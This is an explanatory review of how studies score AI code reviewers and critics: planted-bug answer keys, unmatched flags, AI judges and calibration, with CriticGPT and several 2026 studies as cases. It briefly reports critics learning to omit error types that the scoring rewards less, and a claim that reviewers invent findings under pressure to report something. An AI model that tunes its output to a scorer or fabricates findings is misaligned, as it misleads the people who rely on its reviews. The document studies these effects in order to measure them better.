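Counting unverified claims as errors can change an error rate severalfold. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on programs with planted defects and had an AI judge label their claims. For one tool, the judge rejected 1 of 94 claims as false and could not verify 7 others. The tool's error rate would be 1.1% if only the rejected claim counted, and 8.5% if the unverified claims counted too.

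Kamba and colleagues counted findings that were plausible but unconfirmed as correct in their broadest measure. The 72 findings break down as follows:

| Label | Findings |
|---|---|
| Matches a vulnerability on the official list | 19 |
| Real, but only informational or low severity | 18 |
| Fully or partly fixed by the developers independently | 6 |
| Plausible but unconfirmed | 5 |
| False positive | 24 |

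Precision, as given earlier, is 66.7% if the five unconfirmed findings count as correct and 59.7% if they don't. If the 18 minor findings don't count either, it falls to 34.7%. Recalculating precision under these rules doesn't require re-examining the code.

### What can domain experts establish?

Experts can judge whether a behaviour matters in practice, which is often the point in dispute. But they may disagree, as Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) found in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, when five specialists in modernising old mainframe software reviewed 24 findings from an AI system. The system had compared a credit-card application with written descriptions of what the application does, and each finding pointed to a possible error or omission in the descriptions. Nobody had planted these errors, so the specialists' task was much like judging unmatched flags.

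The researchers started with 96 records. They removed seven because an AI verifier considered the underlying answers wrong, and merged eight duplicates. They drew the 24 findings from the remaining 81. Each specialist saw the question, the answers according to the code and the document, and links to both sources. They worked individually and could choose "genuine", "false positive" or "unable to determine".

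By majority vote, the five specialists called 15 findings genuine and 7 false, and they tied on 2. The share of genuine findings was between 62.5% and 71%, depending on how the ties count. All five gave a definite verdict on 18 findings, but they were unanimous on only 6 of those. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.13).

Most of the disagreement was about what the new system should preserve. Seven findings were about things like record content and which fields users could edit, and 34 of the 35 votes on them were "genuine". Another ten were about screens and navigation, and votes on those split 24 to 24, with two abstentions, because the specialists disagreed about how much of the old interface to keep. More experts probably would not have resolved this, but a written decision about the interface might have.

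Experts may also be influenced by a verdict they have already seen. In a separate check, Erata and colleagues gave one expert 120 AI verdicts on the original documents, together with AI-drafted assessments of whether those verdicts were right. The expert changed 25 of the drafts, but might have disagreed more often without them.

### What can a panel of AI models establish?

AI judges are cheap enough to check every flag, and some agree closely with people. *CheckerBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write programs that scan code for bugs. An AI judge assessed the results, and 556 of its 600 labels (92.7%) matched the majority of three human raters. Chance alone would have produced about 50.6% agreement, given how often the judge and the raters each answered yes. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was (92.7 − 50.6) / (100 − 50.6) = 0.85.

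The AI verifier in the study by Erata and colleagues did much worse, agreeing with the specialists' majority on 15 of the 22 findings without a tied vote (68%). Chance agreement would have been about 55%, so kappa was 0.29. The specialists did not agree well among themselves either, which limits how closely anyone could match their majority. In some cases, the specialists were also judging whether the document was complete enough, while the verifier was checking whether the reported defect followed from the code. The researchers concluded that reviewers should answer both questions explicitly.

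Different models can apply different definitions of a flaw. Kamba and colleagues had three models assess five disputed bugs from an earlier benchmark. One model rejected all five, another rejected four, and the third accepted four. One bug was a memory leak in code that always exited immediately afterwards, which is bad practice but which an attacker could not exploit. A majority vote among models would produce a verdict, but it would not settle which definition the study should use.

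Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share the same mistakes. Kwon had another AI model recheck 40 of the judge's decisions, and it agreed with all 40. Kwon described this as a second model's agreement rather than verification. A single model may also give different answers to the same question. In Dong's (2026) study of AI code auditors, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, one AI rater had to decide whether the specification left the required behaviour open. It saw 11 items twice, with identical text and evidence, and gave the same answer both times on only 7.

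### What can tests and other mechanical checks establish?

Researchers can check some claims by running the program. If the flagged flaw is that the rating function crashes on an empty list, anyone can run the function on an empty list to confirm it. This test is repeatable and does not depend on trusting the judge. It shows how the program behaves, but whether that behaviour is a flaw depends on the specification.

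Researchers sometimes use a reference solution in place of a complete specification and look for inputs on which its output differs from that of the program being checked. In a planted-error study, the obvious reference is the original program, but comparing against it cannot confirm a flaw that both versions share, such as the rating function's crash on an empty list.

Dong used a reference solution to investigate flags on 150 Python functions that had passed both a visible and a hidden set of tests. An AI auditor read each function eight times and raised a serious objection to 20 of them. Another model extracted the specific inputs named in those objections, without seeing the reference solution or the hidden tests. Dong then ran each function and its reference solution on the extracted inputs:

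| Result | Flagged functions |
|---|---|
| Outputs differed on an input that the hidden tests did not cover | 2 |
| Outputs agreed on all extracted inputs | 9 |
| No valid input could be extracted | 9 |

Dong declined to call any of these flags a true positive or a false alarm. A function can produce different output and still meet its specification, which may allow either result. A flag can also be right when the outputs agree on the extracted inputs, because the flaw might appear on another input or exist in both programs. For the remaining nine, there was nothing to run. So the result doesn't mean that 10% of the flags were right and 90% were wrong.

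Dong's other experiments suggest that specifications often leave the required output open. Two AI raters examined 57 functions that had failed hidden tests but that none of the first three groups of auditors had flagged. They agreed that the specification did not settle the expected output in 44 cases. Later, a model received the failing inputs for 32 such functions, without the expected outputs, and wrote a rule to fill the gap in each specification. Its rule completely contradicted the hidden tests in 23 cases. A failed test may therefore mean only that the programmer and the test's author interpreted the task differently.

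In *TestJack*, an AI agent writes a test that the reference solution passes and the code under review fails. A second agent then labels the test valid, questionable or invalid, using only the task description to decide what the code must do. If a requirement is merely implied and most of the AI models tested don't meet it, the system attributes the failure to the description instead of the code. The researchers acknowledge that models may also miss a clear requirement or share a misunderstanding.

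This extra step matters because many differences from a reference solution are hard to interpret. The researchers cite *PatchDiff*, an earlier study of code fixes that behaved differently from the developers' own. The study could confirm that a fix was incorrect for only 28.6% of the differing fixes it reviewed, and it could not judge most of them either way.

Flags about contradictions within the material are often easier to settle. Dong built 74 scientific reports with no planted errors, and an AI auditor flagged 12. An AI agent took a closer look and found that 8 of the flags described real mistakes in how Dong had built the reports, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The other 4 relied on wrong calculations or a syntax error that did not exist.

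Researchers can check algebra with a computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly. If a paper equates (x + 1)² with x² + 1, the system can show that the two sides differ by 2x. It cannot show whether this is a typing mistake that the next line corrects, or whether the paper's conclusion depends on it. Numerical checks need a tolerance for rounding. When Dong re-ran the calculations behind reports with planted errors, the comparison missed four altered results because the values were close to zero and the changes fell within the default tolerance.

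Developers can provide evidence too. Kamba and colleagues ranked a developer's fix as the strongest evidence for a bug, followed by a maintainer's acknowledgement, an independent reproduction and the researchers' own analysis. They submitted eight proposed fixes to software projects. Two of the bugs gained outside support, one through a later fix and one through a maintainer's approval. Maintainers rejected two others as false positives, which shows why researchers' confidence in their own findings is weak evidence. The other four submissions were still open.

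### Testing the judge with fabricated claims

If a judge accepts every claim, every critic looks accurate. Researchers can detect such a judge by mixing false claims of their own with real ones and checking whether the judge can tell them apart.

Kwon's AI judge found no false claims among 178 made by one code-review system, which could mean that the system was accurate or that the judge was lenient. The judge also rejected all 206 fabricated claims that Kwon had placed among the real ones, but these were easy to spot because some referred to names that did not appear in the code.

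Kwon then made a harder set by changing a detail in each of 12 claims that the judge had accepted. Some changes moved the problem to the wrong place, some attributed the correct program's behaviour to the faulty one, and others altered a quantity or unit. Kwon mixed these with 12 unaltered claims. The judge rejected all 12 altered claims, accepted 11 of the unaltered ones, and abstained on the other.

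This result makes it less likely that the judge was lenient, but it does not establish a low error rate. Six of the 12 fabrications were claims that the code was correct, so the judge could have rejected them for not describing a defect. Only the other six required it to read the code. When a judge makes no errors in *n* trials, a common approximation puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate at 3/*n*. The judge could therefore accept up to about 25% of such fabrications, or 50% if only the six that required reading the code count. To lower the limit to 5%, it would have to reject 60 in a row.

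The 11 accepted claims are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Kwon drew the real claims from those the same judge had already accepted. The result therefore partly measures the judge's consistency. An independent expert would have to confirm the claims before the result could show that the judge recognises real flaws.

Small details of a test's design can show the judge which claims are fabricated. In Kwon's first version of the harder test, the identifiers showed which claims were fabricated, and real and false claims alternated. Kwon discarded that version, gave the claims neutral identifiers and put them in random order. In the test with easy fabrications, the fabrications had "SEED" in their identifiers, so Kwon repeated part of that test with neutral identifiers. The judge still rejected all 12 fabrications and accepted all 35 real claims.

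### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true share of real flaws. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 10% of real ones. As before, *v* is the true share of unmatched flags that are real. Let *p* be the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of the real flags and 20% of the others:

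p = 0.9v + 0.2(1 − v) = 0.2 + 0.7v

Rearranging gives v = (p − 0.2) / 0.7. If the judge accepts 62 of 100 unmatched flags, an estimated 0.42 / 0.7 = 60% of them are real. As a check, the judge would accept 54 of the 60 real flags and 8 of the 40 false ones, which totals 62.

In general, v = (p − e) / (s − e), where *s* and *e* are the judge's acceptance rates for real flaws and false claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Researchers estimate *s* and *e* from a separate *calibration set* of claims whose true labels they know.

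Without the correction, the same judge can favour one critic over another. The table applies the judge's average error rates to critics A and B from the earlier example, with nitpicks counted as false:

| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched flags | 140 | 30 |
| Real flaws among them | 90 (64%) | 5 (17%) |
| Flags the judge accepts | 91 (65%) | 9.5 (32%) |
| Credited precision before correction | 75.5% | 74.4% |
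| Credited precision after correction | 75% | 69% |

The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out for A but not for B, which has many more false flags for the judge to wrongly accept than real ones to wrongly reject. At these error rates, the judge overstates the share of real flaws when the true share is below two-thirds and understates it when the share is higher.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unreliable when *s* and *e* are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the study by Erata and colleagues, the AI verifier accepted 11 of the 15 findings that the specialists considered genuine and 3 of the 7 they considered false. Those rates differ by only about 0.30, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share would change the corrected figure by more than three points.

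A small calibration set causes a similar problem. Kwon's control is consistent with a judge that accepts anywhere from 0% to about 25% of false claims. If such a judge accepted 60% of a critic's flags and never rejected a real flaw, the share of flags that were real could be anywhere from 47% to 60%.

Using the same correction for several critics also assumes that the judge assesses all of their flags equally well. If one critic's false claims are more convincing, the judge will accept more of them and the correction will be too small. The formula also estimates only how many flags are right, not which ones, so it can improve a published precision figure but cannot correct the reward for an individual flag.

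## How did OpenAI's CriticGPT study treat unplanted bugs?

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues published their study of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The study had no explicit rule for unplanted bugs. Raters judged each critique as a whole, and a correct report of an unplanted bug could help the critique on some questions, hurt it on others or make no difference. The study set a pattern for testing AI critics with planted bugs, but its scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from old models and short pieces of Python.

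The closest earlier work was a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, who trained models to criticise summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that those critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws than they found alone. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to programming questions from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

### How contractors planted the bugs

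Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT's answers, a step the researchers called *tampering*. In the paper's example, a user wants a list of *n* separate lists. The contractor replaces working code with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats the same list *n* times, so changing one changes them all. Contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and these descriptions served as the answer key.

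OpenAI also gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for the critics and the research team to find. Small models that the researchers trained to tell altered code from unaltered code did poorly, which suggests that tampering left no obvious traces.

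Contractors did not have to find or fix mistakes that ChatGPT had already made, so the answer key could be incomplete from the start.

### The rating form

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from AI models, and the fourth was a "gold critique" assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), having the same person plant the bug and compare the critiques made it easy to tell whether a critique had caught the planted bug.

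The researchers hid the source of each critique, but contractors could presumably recognise their own wording, and they typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, no contractors rated their own critiques.

Contractors occasionally judged a model's critique more comprehensive than the gold critique, which described the planted bugs. In those cases, the model had probably found a serious problem that nobody planted.

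Contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale of 1 to 7. The table shows how a correct report of an unplanted bug could affect each answer.

| Question | Effect of reporting a real unplanted bug |
|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the particular planted bug? | No credit |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Credit if the rater considers the unplanted bug clear and severe |
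| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Penalty if the rater considers the bug minor |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No penalty if the rater accepts that the bug is real |
| How concise is it? | Possible penalty for the extra length |
| How good is it overall, compared with the others? | Possible credit |

In the function that averages customer ratings, the planted bug is the off-by-one error and the unplanted bug is the crash on an empty list. A critique that reports only the crash gets the lowest score on the first question. It also loses points for completeness because it omits the off-by-one error. A critique that reports both bugs should score higher for completeness than one that reports only the planted bug, if the rater considers the crash important.

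Showing four critiques together can also change the scores. A rater who overlooked the crash might learn about it from one critique and then mark down the others for omitting it. But a rater who can't confirm an obscure bug may answer 4, for "unsure", on the fake-problem question. Because the researchers compared scores within each group of four, the critique reporting that bug would do worse on this question than one that scored 1, even if the bug is real.

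The study's rating form comes close to reporting unplanted bugs separately, because it has different questions for planted bugs, nitpicks and false claims. But it has no count of verified unplanted bugs. Their effect is mixed into the scores for completeness and overall quality, which also depend on whether the critique caught the planted bug.

### Why the answers don't give a precision figure

The contractors recorded only whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one fake problem. Calculating precision requires a verdict on each flag, which they did not record.

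In one of the paper's sample critiques, CriticGPT reviewed a ChatGPT function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a directory with a similar name could get past the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and that its error messages might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues commented that CriticGPT had overstated the severity of these other issues. The form let a rater record that this critique contained a nitpick, but not whether it contained one or two.

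Without the number of fake problems per critique, the share of comments that are false could vary widely. Suppose each critique contains four comments, CriticGPT's average in its standard configuration, and 40% of critiques contain at least one fake problem. Then 10% of all comments are false if each of those critiques contains exactly one fake problem, and 40% are false if all four of their comments are.

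Comparisons between critics can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one critic makes four comments per critique and 90% of them are true, while another makes two and 81% are true. If errors occur independently, about 66% of each critic's critiques contain no false claim (0.9⁴ = 0.81² ≈ 66%). The two critics therefore get the same score on fake problems, although the second critic's comments are false almost twice as often.

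McAleese and colleagues used the terms precision and recall only as an informal analogy. Their main results were preference rates, meaning how often raters preferred one critic's work to another's. They converted these into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess, using the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two critics' scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

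Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% on planted bugs. A critic can win most such comparisons even if many of its comments are wrong, as long as its rivals do worse. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outside researchers can't label the individual comments.

### Why the researchers wanted a reference bug

Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique included the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues thought this was because the first question is more objective.

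The researchers also measured agreement on overall quality. They checked whether two people who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, breaking ties at random. Agreement was low for critiques of poorly rated answers taken directly from ChatGPT's training data. It was significantly higher for critiques of answers with a planted bug and a written description of it.

The description may not explain all of this improvement. Planted bugs were also more severe on average, which could have made it easier to tell which critique was better.

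Agreement matters in training because the critic learns from a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate each critique. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, where GPT-4 replaced the human raters. The researchers suspected that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model. Another possible reason is that many unaltered answers contain no severe bug, so the critics had fewer examples to learn from.

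Raters can disagree about whether a critic has found a program's fault even when the program is known to be faulty. Dong had two AI raters examine one round of an auditor's reviews of 110 faulty programs. The auditor reported something on nine of them and described the actual failure on five to seven, depending on how the raters' verdicts were combined. The raters' agreement was modest (kappa = 0.39). The programs had failed hidden tests, but nobody had planted the bugs, so the raters had no description of each bug from someone who had inserted it.

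In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed less on the only questions that could give a critic credit for a serious unplanted bug than they did on whether it had found the reference bug. Reference bugs therefore measure a narrower ability more reliably.

### The test on "flawless" answers

One experiment used no planted errors. The researchers took a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first human rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. They generated one CriticGPT critique for each answer. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view.

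In 24% of those cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test, a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

The test is evidence that CriticGPT could find real problems that nobody had planted. The researchers counted hundreds of errors in the supposedly flawless data.

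However, the comparison doesn't show that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, which may already have been worse than average. Suppose unaided raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, and the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60. Unaided raters would then also mark down 24% of the flagged answers. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, selection alone could explain the gap.

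Seeing a critique may also have influenced the contractors. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems a model invented. A better test would have some raters review the flagged answers with the critiques and others review the same answers without them.

The 24% figure is not CriticGPT's precision either, because the other 76% of cases can include true but minor problems as well as false claims, and one critique can contain several comments. The test also doesn't measure how many errors the critic missed, because contractors did not review the unflagged answers in the same way. This is one of the biases of checking only flagged items.

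### How planted bugs differed from natural ones

The researchers also tested critics on code with natural bugs. In each case, an earlier rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and identified a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones, and the researchers judged them easier to catch based on how often human reviewers wrote comprehensive critiques.

*RTLReviewBench* found the opposite, possibly because of how its bugs were planted. They were automatic changes to a single operator, such as a flipped comparison, which may be easier to spot than a bug in code that a model wrote to look right. OpenAI instead paid people to invent subtle bugs and test them against a critic.

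Other studies differ on how realistic planted bugs are. *BugPilot* (2025) had AI agents add features to software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. These bugs were harder for current agents to fix than those in existing synthetic datasets, and their types were closer to those of natural bugs. But a controlled study in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell bugs planted by a language model from natural ones.

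Both results could be right, since each planted bug may look natural on its own even if the collection has too few bugs of certain types.

### What CriticGPT learned to leave out

The mix of bug types mattered because most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering. McAleese and colleagues compared how well each critic caught planted bugs with how complete its critiques of natural bugs were. Relative to ChatGPT, the basic version of CriticGPT did better on the planted bugs than on the natural ones. The researchers reported that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

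On natural bugs, this version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers said this was because it was more cautious about making claims and ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT they trained with a more comparable amount of data and computing power.

Planted-only scoring gives critics a reason to ignore unplanted bugs. CriticGPT's reward model instead learned from overall ratings, which could include credit for unplanted bugs. The omissions evidently still occurred, possibly because a critic has few chances to earn credit for a rare type of error. Raters who had been given a description of one bug may also have looked less carefully for others.

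A search procedure helped the critic cover more problems and improved its results on both planted and natural bugs. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer, forcing the model to quote passages and comment on them. It then chose the critique with the best combination of predicted rating and a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more nitpicks and invented problems, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

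### How later studies changed the scoring

Some studies in 2026 still counted only the planted errors that a reviewer caught, as Litvak did. Others began to judge individual comments, including those about problems the study had not planted.

OpenAI had changed its approach by December 2025. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described a code reviewer that could search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the new article described as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. In the new evaluation, people assessed comments on recent changes to open-source projects. Nobody planted bugs, so a comment could count as correct without matching a list of planted bugs. The article reported separate figures for incorrect comments, high-impact comments and the number of comments per change.

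The developers calculated a comment's value by multiplying the probability that it was correct by the loss it would prevent, then subtracting the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. A true comment about style could therefore have negative value.

Trębacz and colleagues also kept a test based on a list of issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It measured how many of those issues the reviewer found with different amounts of computing power. The researchers acknowledged that this test couldn't show whether any new findings were correct without further human checking.

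*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used real bugs that software projects had later fixed. An AI judge labelled each review comment a "bug hit", a "valid suggestion" or "noise". A correct report of a different bug counts as a valid suggestion, which lowers the reviewer's precision but raises its "usefulness rate", the share of comments that are either hits or valid suggestions. These two figures resemble planted-only and credited precision, respectively. However, valid suggestions also include style improvements, so the usefulness rate doesn't measure how many additional bugs a reviewer found.

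*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a version of the first question on CriticGPT's form. Three AI reviewers examined 90 proposed code changes written by AI agents and rejected faulty ones 205 times. Two AIs classified each rejection by whether it named the known defect, named it partially or described something else, and most rejections named it.

Shen and colleagues then examined the main claim in each of 27 rejections of correct changes. They mixed these with 27 rejections of faulty changes so that the coders couldn't tell which were false alarms. Most of the false alarms were about behaviour also present in the project's official fix, so tests based on that fix could not confirm them. No human validated the coders' labels.

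## How much does the scoring choice change results in code review studies?

McAleese and colleagues did not report a precision figure for CriticGPT that readers could recompute under another scoring rule. Several later code review studies do, or give enough counts to calculate one. The choice of rule can change precision greatly. In PROBE, which compares AI findings with bugs that maintainers later fixed, precision is about 7% if only listed bugs count and about 85% if verified unlisted bugs count too.

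### Song's planted-only figures

In the October 2026 study with 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code and text, Song used planted-only scoring to compare ten ways of reviewing. These differed in the model, the context and whether the reviewer saw the original request. The results cover 856 reviews, excluding failed sessions and one run with doubtful records. The table shows four of the ten ways, including those with the highest and lowest precision.

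| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song averaged each score over sessions, so F1 doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.

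Taken literally, these figures mean that 65% to 79% of the flags were wrong. Song offers little evidence about what the unmatched flags contained. A keyword search of 1,995 unmatched flags from the GPT and Gemini reviewers traced 187 of them (9.4%) to factual errors by the reviewer, most often a false claim that some feature or tool does not exist. Nobody validated that search, and it leaves more than 90% of the flags unexplained. These reviewers labelled 54.7% of their unmatched flags major or critical, compared with 70.0% of their matched ones. They therefore did not label most of the unmatched flags as nitpicks, although a false claim can also get a high severity label.

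A small difference in how many unmatched flags are correct could also change the ranking by precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads GPT-5.4 by 6.5 percentage points. Under credited scoring, GPT-5.4 would overtake it if half of Gemini's unmatched flags and more than 54.5% of GPT-5.4's were correct.

### Did a second review round add 62% more false alarms?

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a reviewer does better with a second look. A session of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece and asked questions about it, another session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer then read the piece again along with the questions and answers. The 30 pieces and their errors came from an earlier experiment, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). The averages per piece were:

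| | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| Repeat reports of those errors | 1.43 | 3.70 |
| Unmatched flags | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| All flags | 9.30 | 15.20 |
| Reported precision | 29.7% | 20.4% |
| Recall | 52.9% | 60.7% |

Unmatched flags rose by 62%. Song concluded that once reviewers have found most of the real errors, pressure to report something leads them to invent findings. The October paper repeats the 62% figure and adds that recall did not improve, but the March results show that recall rose by about 8 percentage points.

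The conclusion about invention doesn't follow from these numbers. After the first round, nearly half of the planted errors remained to be found, along with any unplanted ones. The total number of flags rose by 63%, but the unmatched share hardly changed, from 56.2% with one round to 55.7% with two.

Reported precision fell because Song counted repeat reports of a planted error against the reviewer. If repeats count as correct flags, precision is 43.8% with one round and 44.3% with two. A repeat wastes the reader's time, but the error it reports exists.

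Repeats may also inflate the 62%. Song's matcher could recognise a repeat only if it described a planted error. Reviewers described each planted error they found about 1.5 times with one round and 2.2 times with two. If they repeated their unmatched claims equally often, the number of different unmatched claims rose only 12%, from about 3.4 to 3.8 per piece. Reviewers may well repeat invented claims less often than real ones, in which case the increase was larger.

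Song's examples suggest that the extra flags were a mixture of nitpicks and real flaws. In one piece of code, the second round produced seven new findings, one of them a planted error. The others included speculative performance concerns, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. Style suggestions are usually nitpicks, but an edge case can be a real bug, like the crash on an empty list in the customer-ratings function. In a pilot, some reviewers criticised the author's answers instead of the material. Song called one such comment valid, but it counted as a false positive. Telling reviewers to leave the answers alone reduced unmatched flags only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

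Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged all of them to be genuine false positives. But these were flags that nearly matched a planted error, so they don't represent the hundreds of other flags. Song also presents this as a check of the matching, but a flag that matches nothing in the answer key can still be right.

However unmatched flags are scored, a second round produced 62% more of them and found only 0.39 more planted errors per piece. If the same share of unmatched flags was right in both conditions, false alarms and correct reports of unplanted flaws both rose by 62%. If half were right, the second round added about 1.6 correct reports of unplanted flaws per piece, four times its gain in planted errors. A reader might then want the second round, and the drop in planted-only F1 from 37.6% to 30.3% would be misleading.

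Changing the matcher, the software that compares flags with the answer key, can shift scores by more than some of the differences under study. For the March experiment, Song improved the matcher's handling of Korean word endings. The F1 for a single review in a new session was 37.6%, up from 28.6% in the original experiment. Song attributes the rise to the matcher because rescoring the old reviews gave a similar figure. The 9-point rise is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the October table.

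Song has also corrected the original comparison. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that reviewing in a new session beat reviewing once in the same session, but that advantage came from the first of three runs. Averaged over the usable runs, the scores are 28.6% and 27.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

### One known bug in each code change

Lu and colleagues applied an equally strict rule to natural bugs. They took 45 faults that had cost a large technology company money, traced each one to the code change that introduced it, and had their AI system review that change. They counted every comment unrelated to the known fault as a false alarm. On average, a change added 417 lines of code and touched eight files, so it could easily have contained other defects.

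With the largest model Lu and colleagues tested, one configuration found 9 of the 45 faults and had a false-alarm rate of 75.4% (24.6% precision). Without the final step, in which the model checks its own comments, the configuration found 14 faults and had a false-alarm rate of 87.8% (12.2% precision). They acknowledge that the scoring rule is stringent but defend it as more objective than asking reviewers whether a comment is useful.

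The researchers calculate the false alarm rate for each code change and then average it over all 45, which adds a distortion. If the system misses the known fault but makes any comment, the rate for that change is 100%, whether it made one comment or ten. A change with no comments apparently counts as 0%. One configuration with a smaller model found none of the faults, so all its comments were false alarms by definition, but its overall rate was only 46.7%. That is 21 out of 45, which implies that it commented on only 21 changes. By this measure it looks better than the configuration that found nine faults. However, the researchers' combined index, which works like F1, gives the smaller-model configuration a score of zero.

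They also calculated the rate using only the changes where the system had found the known fault. For the configuration that found nine known faults, the rate falls from 75.4% to 43.5%. Its other comments on those changes still count as false alarms, including any that were right.

Checking those comments would not have taken very long. Lu and colleagues report that a team of five experienced C++ developers took about six minutes to verify the comments on a new case. At that pace, the team could check all 45 cases in about four and a half hours.

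### Measures other than precision

Luo and colleagues did not report precision. They drew their 882 reference comments from comparisons between AI-written programs and reference solutions. To check whether this method produces comments that people would make, they tried it on 100 code changes that humans had reviewed, comparing the first version of each change with the version developers accepted. The method recovered about 102 of the 126 human comments. This is good evidence that the listed concerns are realistic, but the list may still be incomplete.

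Reviewers who saw only the finished code matched 23.0% of the listed comments on average. Those who also worked from an organised summary of how the coding agent had developed the program matched 30.4%. The gap depends heavily on which comments count:

| Comments in the answer key | Code only | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 51 that explain a failed test | 22.9% | 40.4% |
| 829 others | 22.8% | 29.7% |

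Some of the other 829 may be only design differences, because a reference solution shows just one acceptable way to do the task. So the contents of the answer key affect recall as well as precision.

The counts also give a rough estimate of the precision figures that Luo and colleagues chose not to publish. For reviews of GPT-5.5's programs with the summary, the 129 matches and 394 comments given earlier imply a precision of about 33%. For programs by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the same method produced 35 matches from 219 comments, or about 16%. (These figures are approximate because one comment can match several listed ones, and several comments can match the same listed one.) The reviewers missed a larger share of the listed problems in the newer model's programs. But the key also contained only 185 comments on those programs, compared with 355 on the older model's, so there was less to match.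 Treating unmatched comments as false alarms would wrongly attribute the effect of the shorter key to the reviewers.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built its answer key from 7,553 user reports of problems with the code for 1,149 machine learning papers. It asked AI agents to predict what would stop someone from reproducing each paper's results. The agents read the paper and its code but could not run anything, and they did not see the user reports.

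An AI judge then labelled each reported problem as an exact match, a semantic match or not found. On papers from one 2026 conference, the best agent's top ten findings exactly matched 25.4% of the problems. Including semantic matches raises this to 58.1%. A semantic match can involve the same evaluation code but a different point of failure. Counting these matches may therefore credit an agent with finding a listed flaw when it found an unlisted one nearby, or no real flaw.

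To measure false positives, Li and colleagues gave the agents code in which developers had already fixed a reported problem, and checked whether the agents still reported that problem. The false-positive rate was between 1.4% and 3.5%, depending on the model. This test counts only reports that match the fixed problem, so an agent could make ten other false claims about the repaired code and still score 0%. The results therefore don't show a precision of more than 96%. The test is useful for catching agents that issue the same stock warnings regardless of the code, and it never penalises an agent for reporting a real flaw that nobody listed.

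### PROBE: 7%, 32% or 85%

Paina and colleagues planted no bugs and built their answer key from the update history of 20 open-source projects. They had a sample of the unmatched findings checked.

The researchers took a copy of each project as it stood on 1 January 2025. They then used language models to identify bug fixes among the 13,254 updates that developers made until 1 July 2026, describe each bug and check that it already existed in the January copy. This left 2,457 bugs. The researchers divided the projects into 740 batches of files for the AI agents to audit. The agents received the January copies, without the later history or internet access.

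A finding matched a listed bug if fixing the underlying cause of either one would also fix the other. In each run of a test on 307 findings, the AI matcher identified at least 65 of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed and made at most one false match. Matching errors therefore can't explain the models' low scores. No model's full audit had a precision above 8.1% or found more than 20.8% of the listed bugs.

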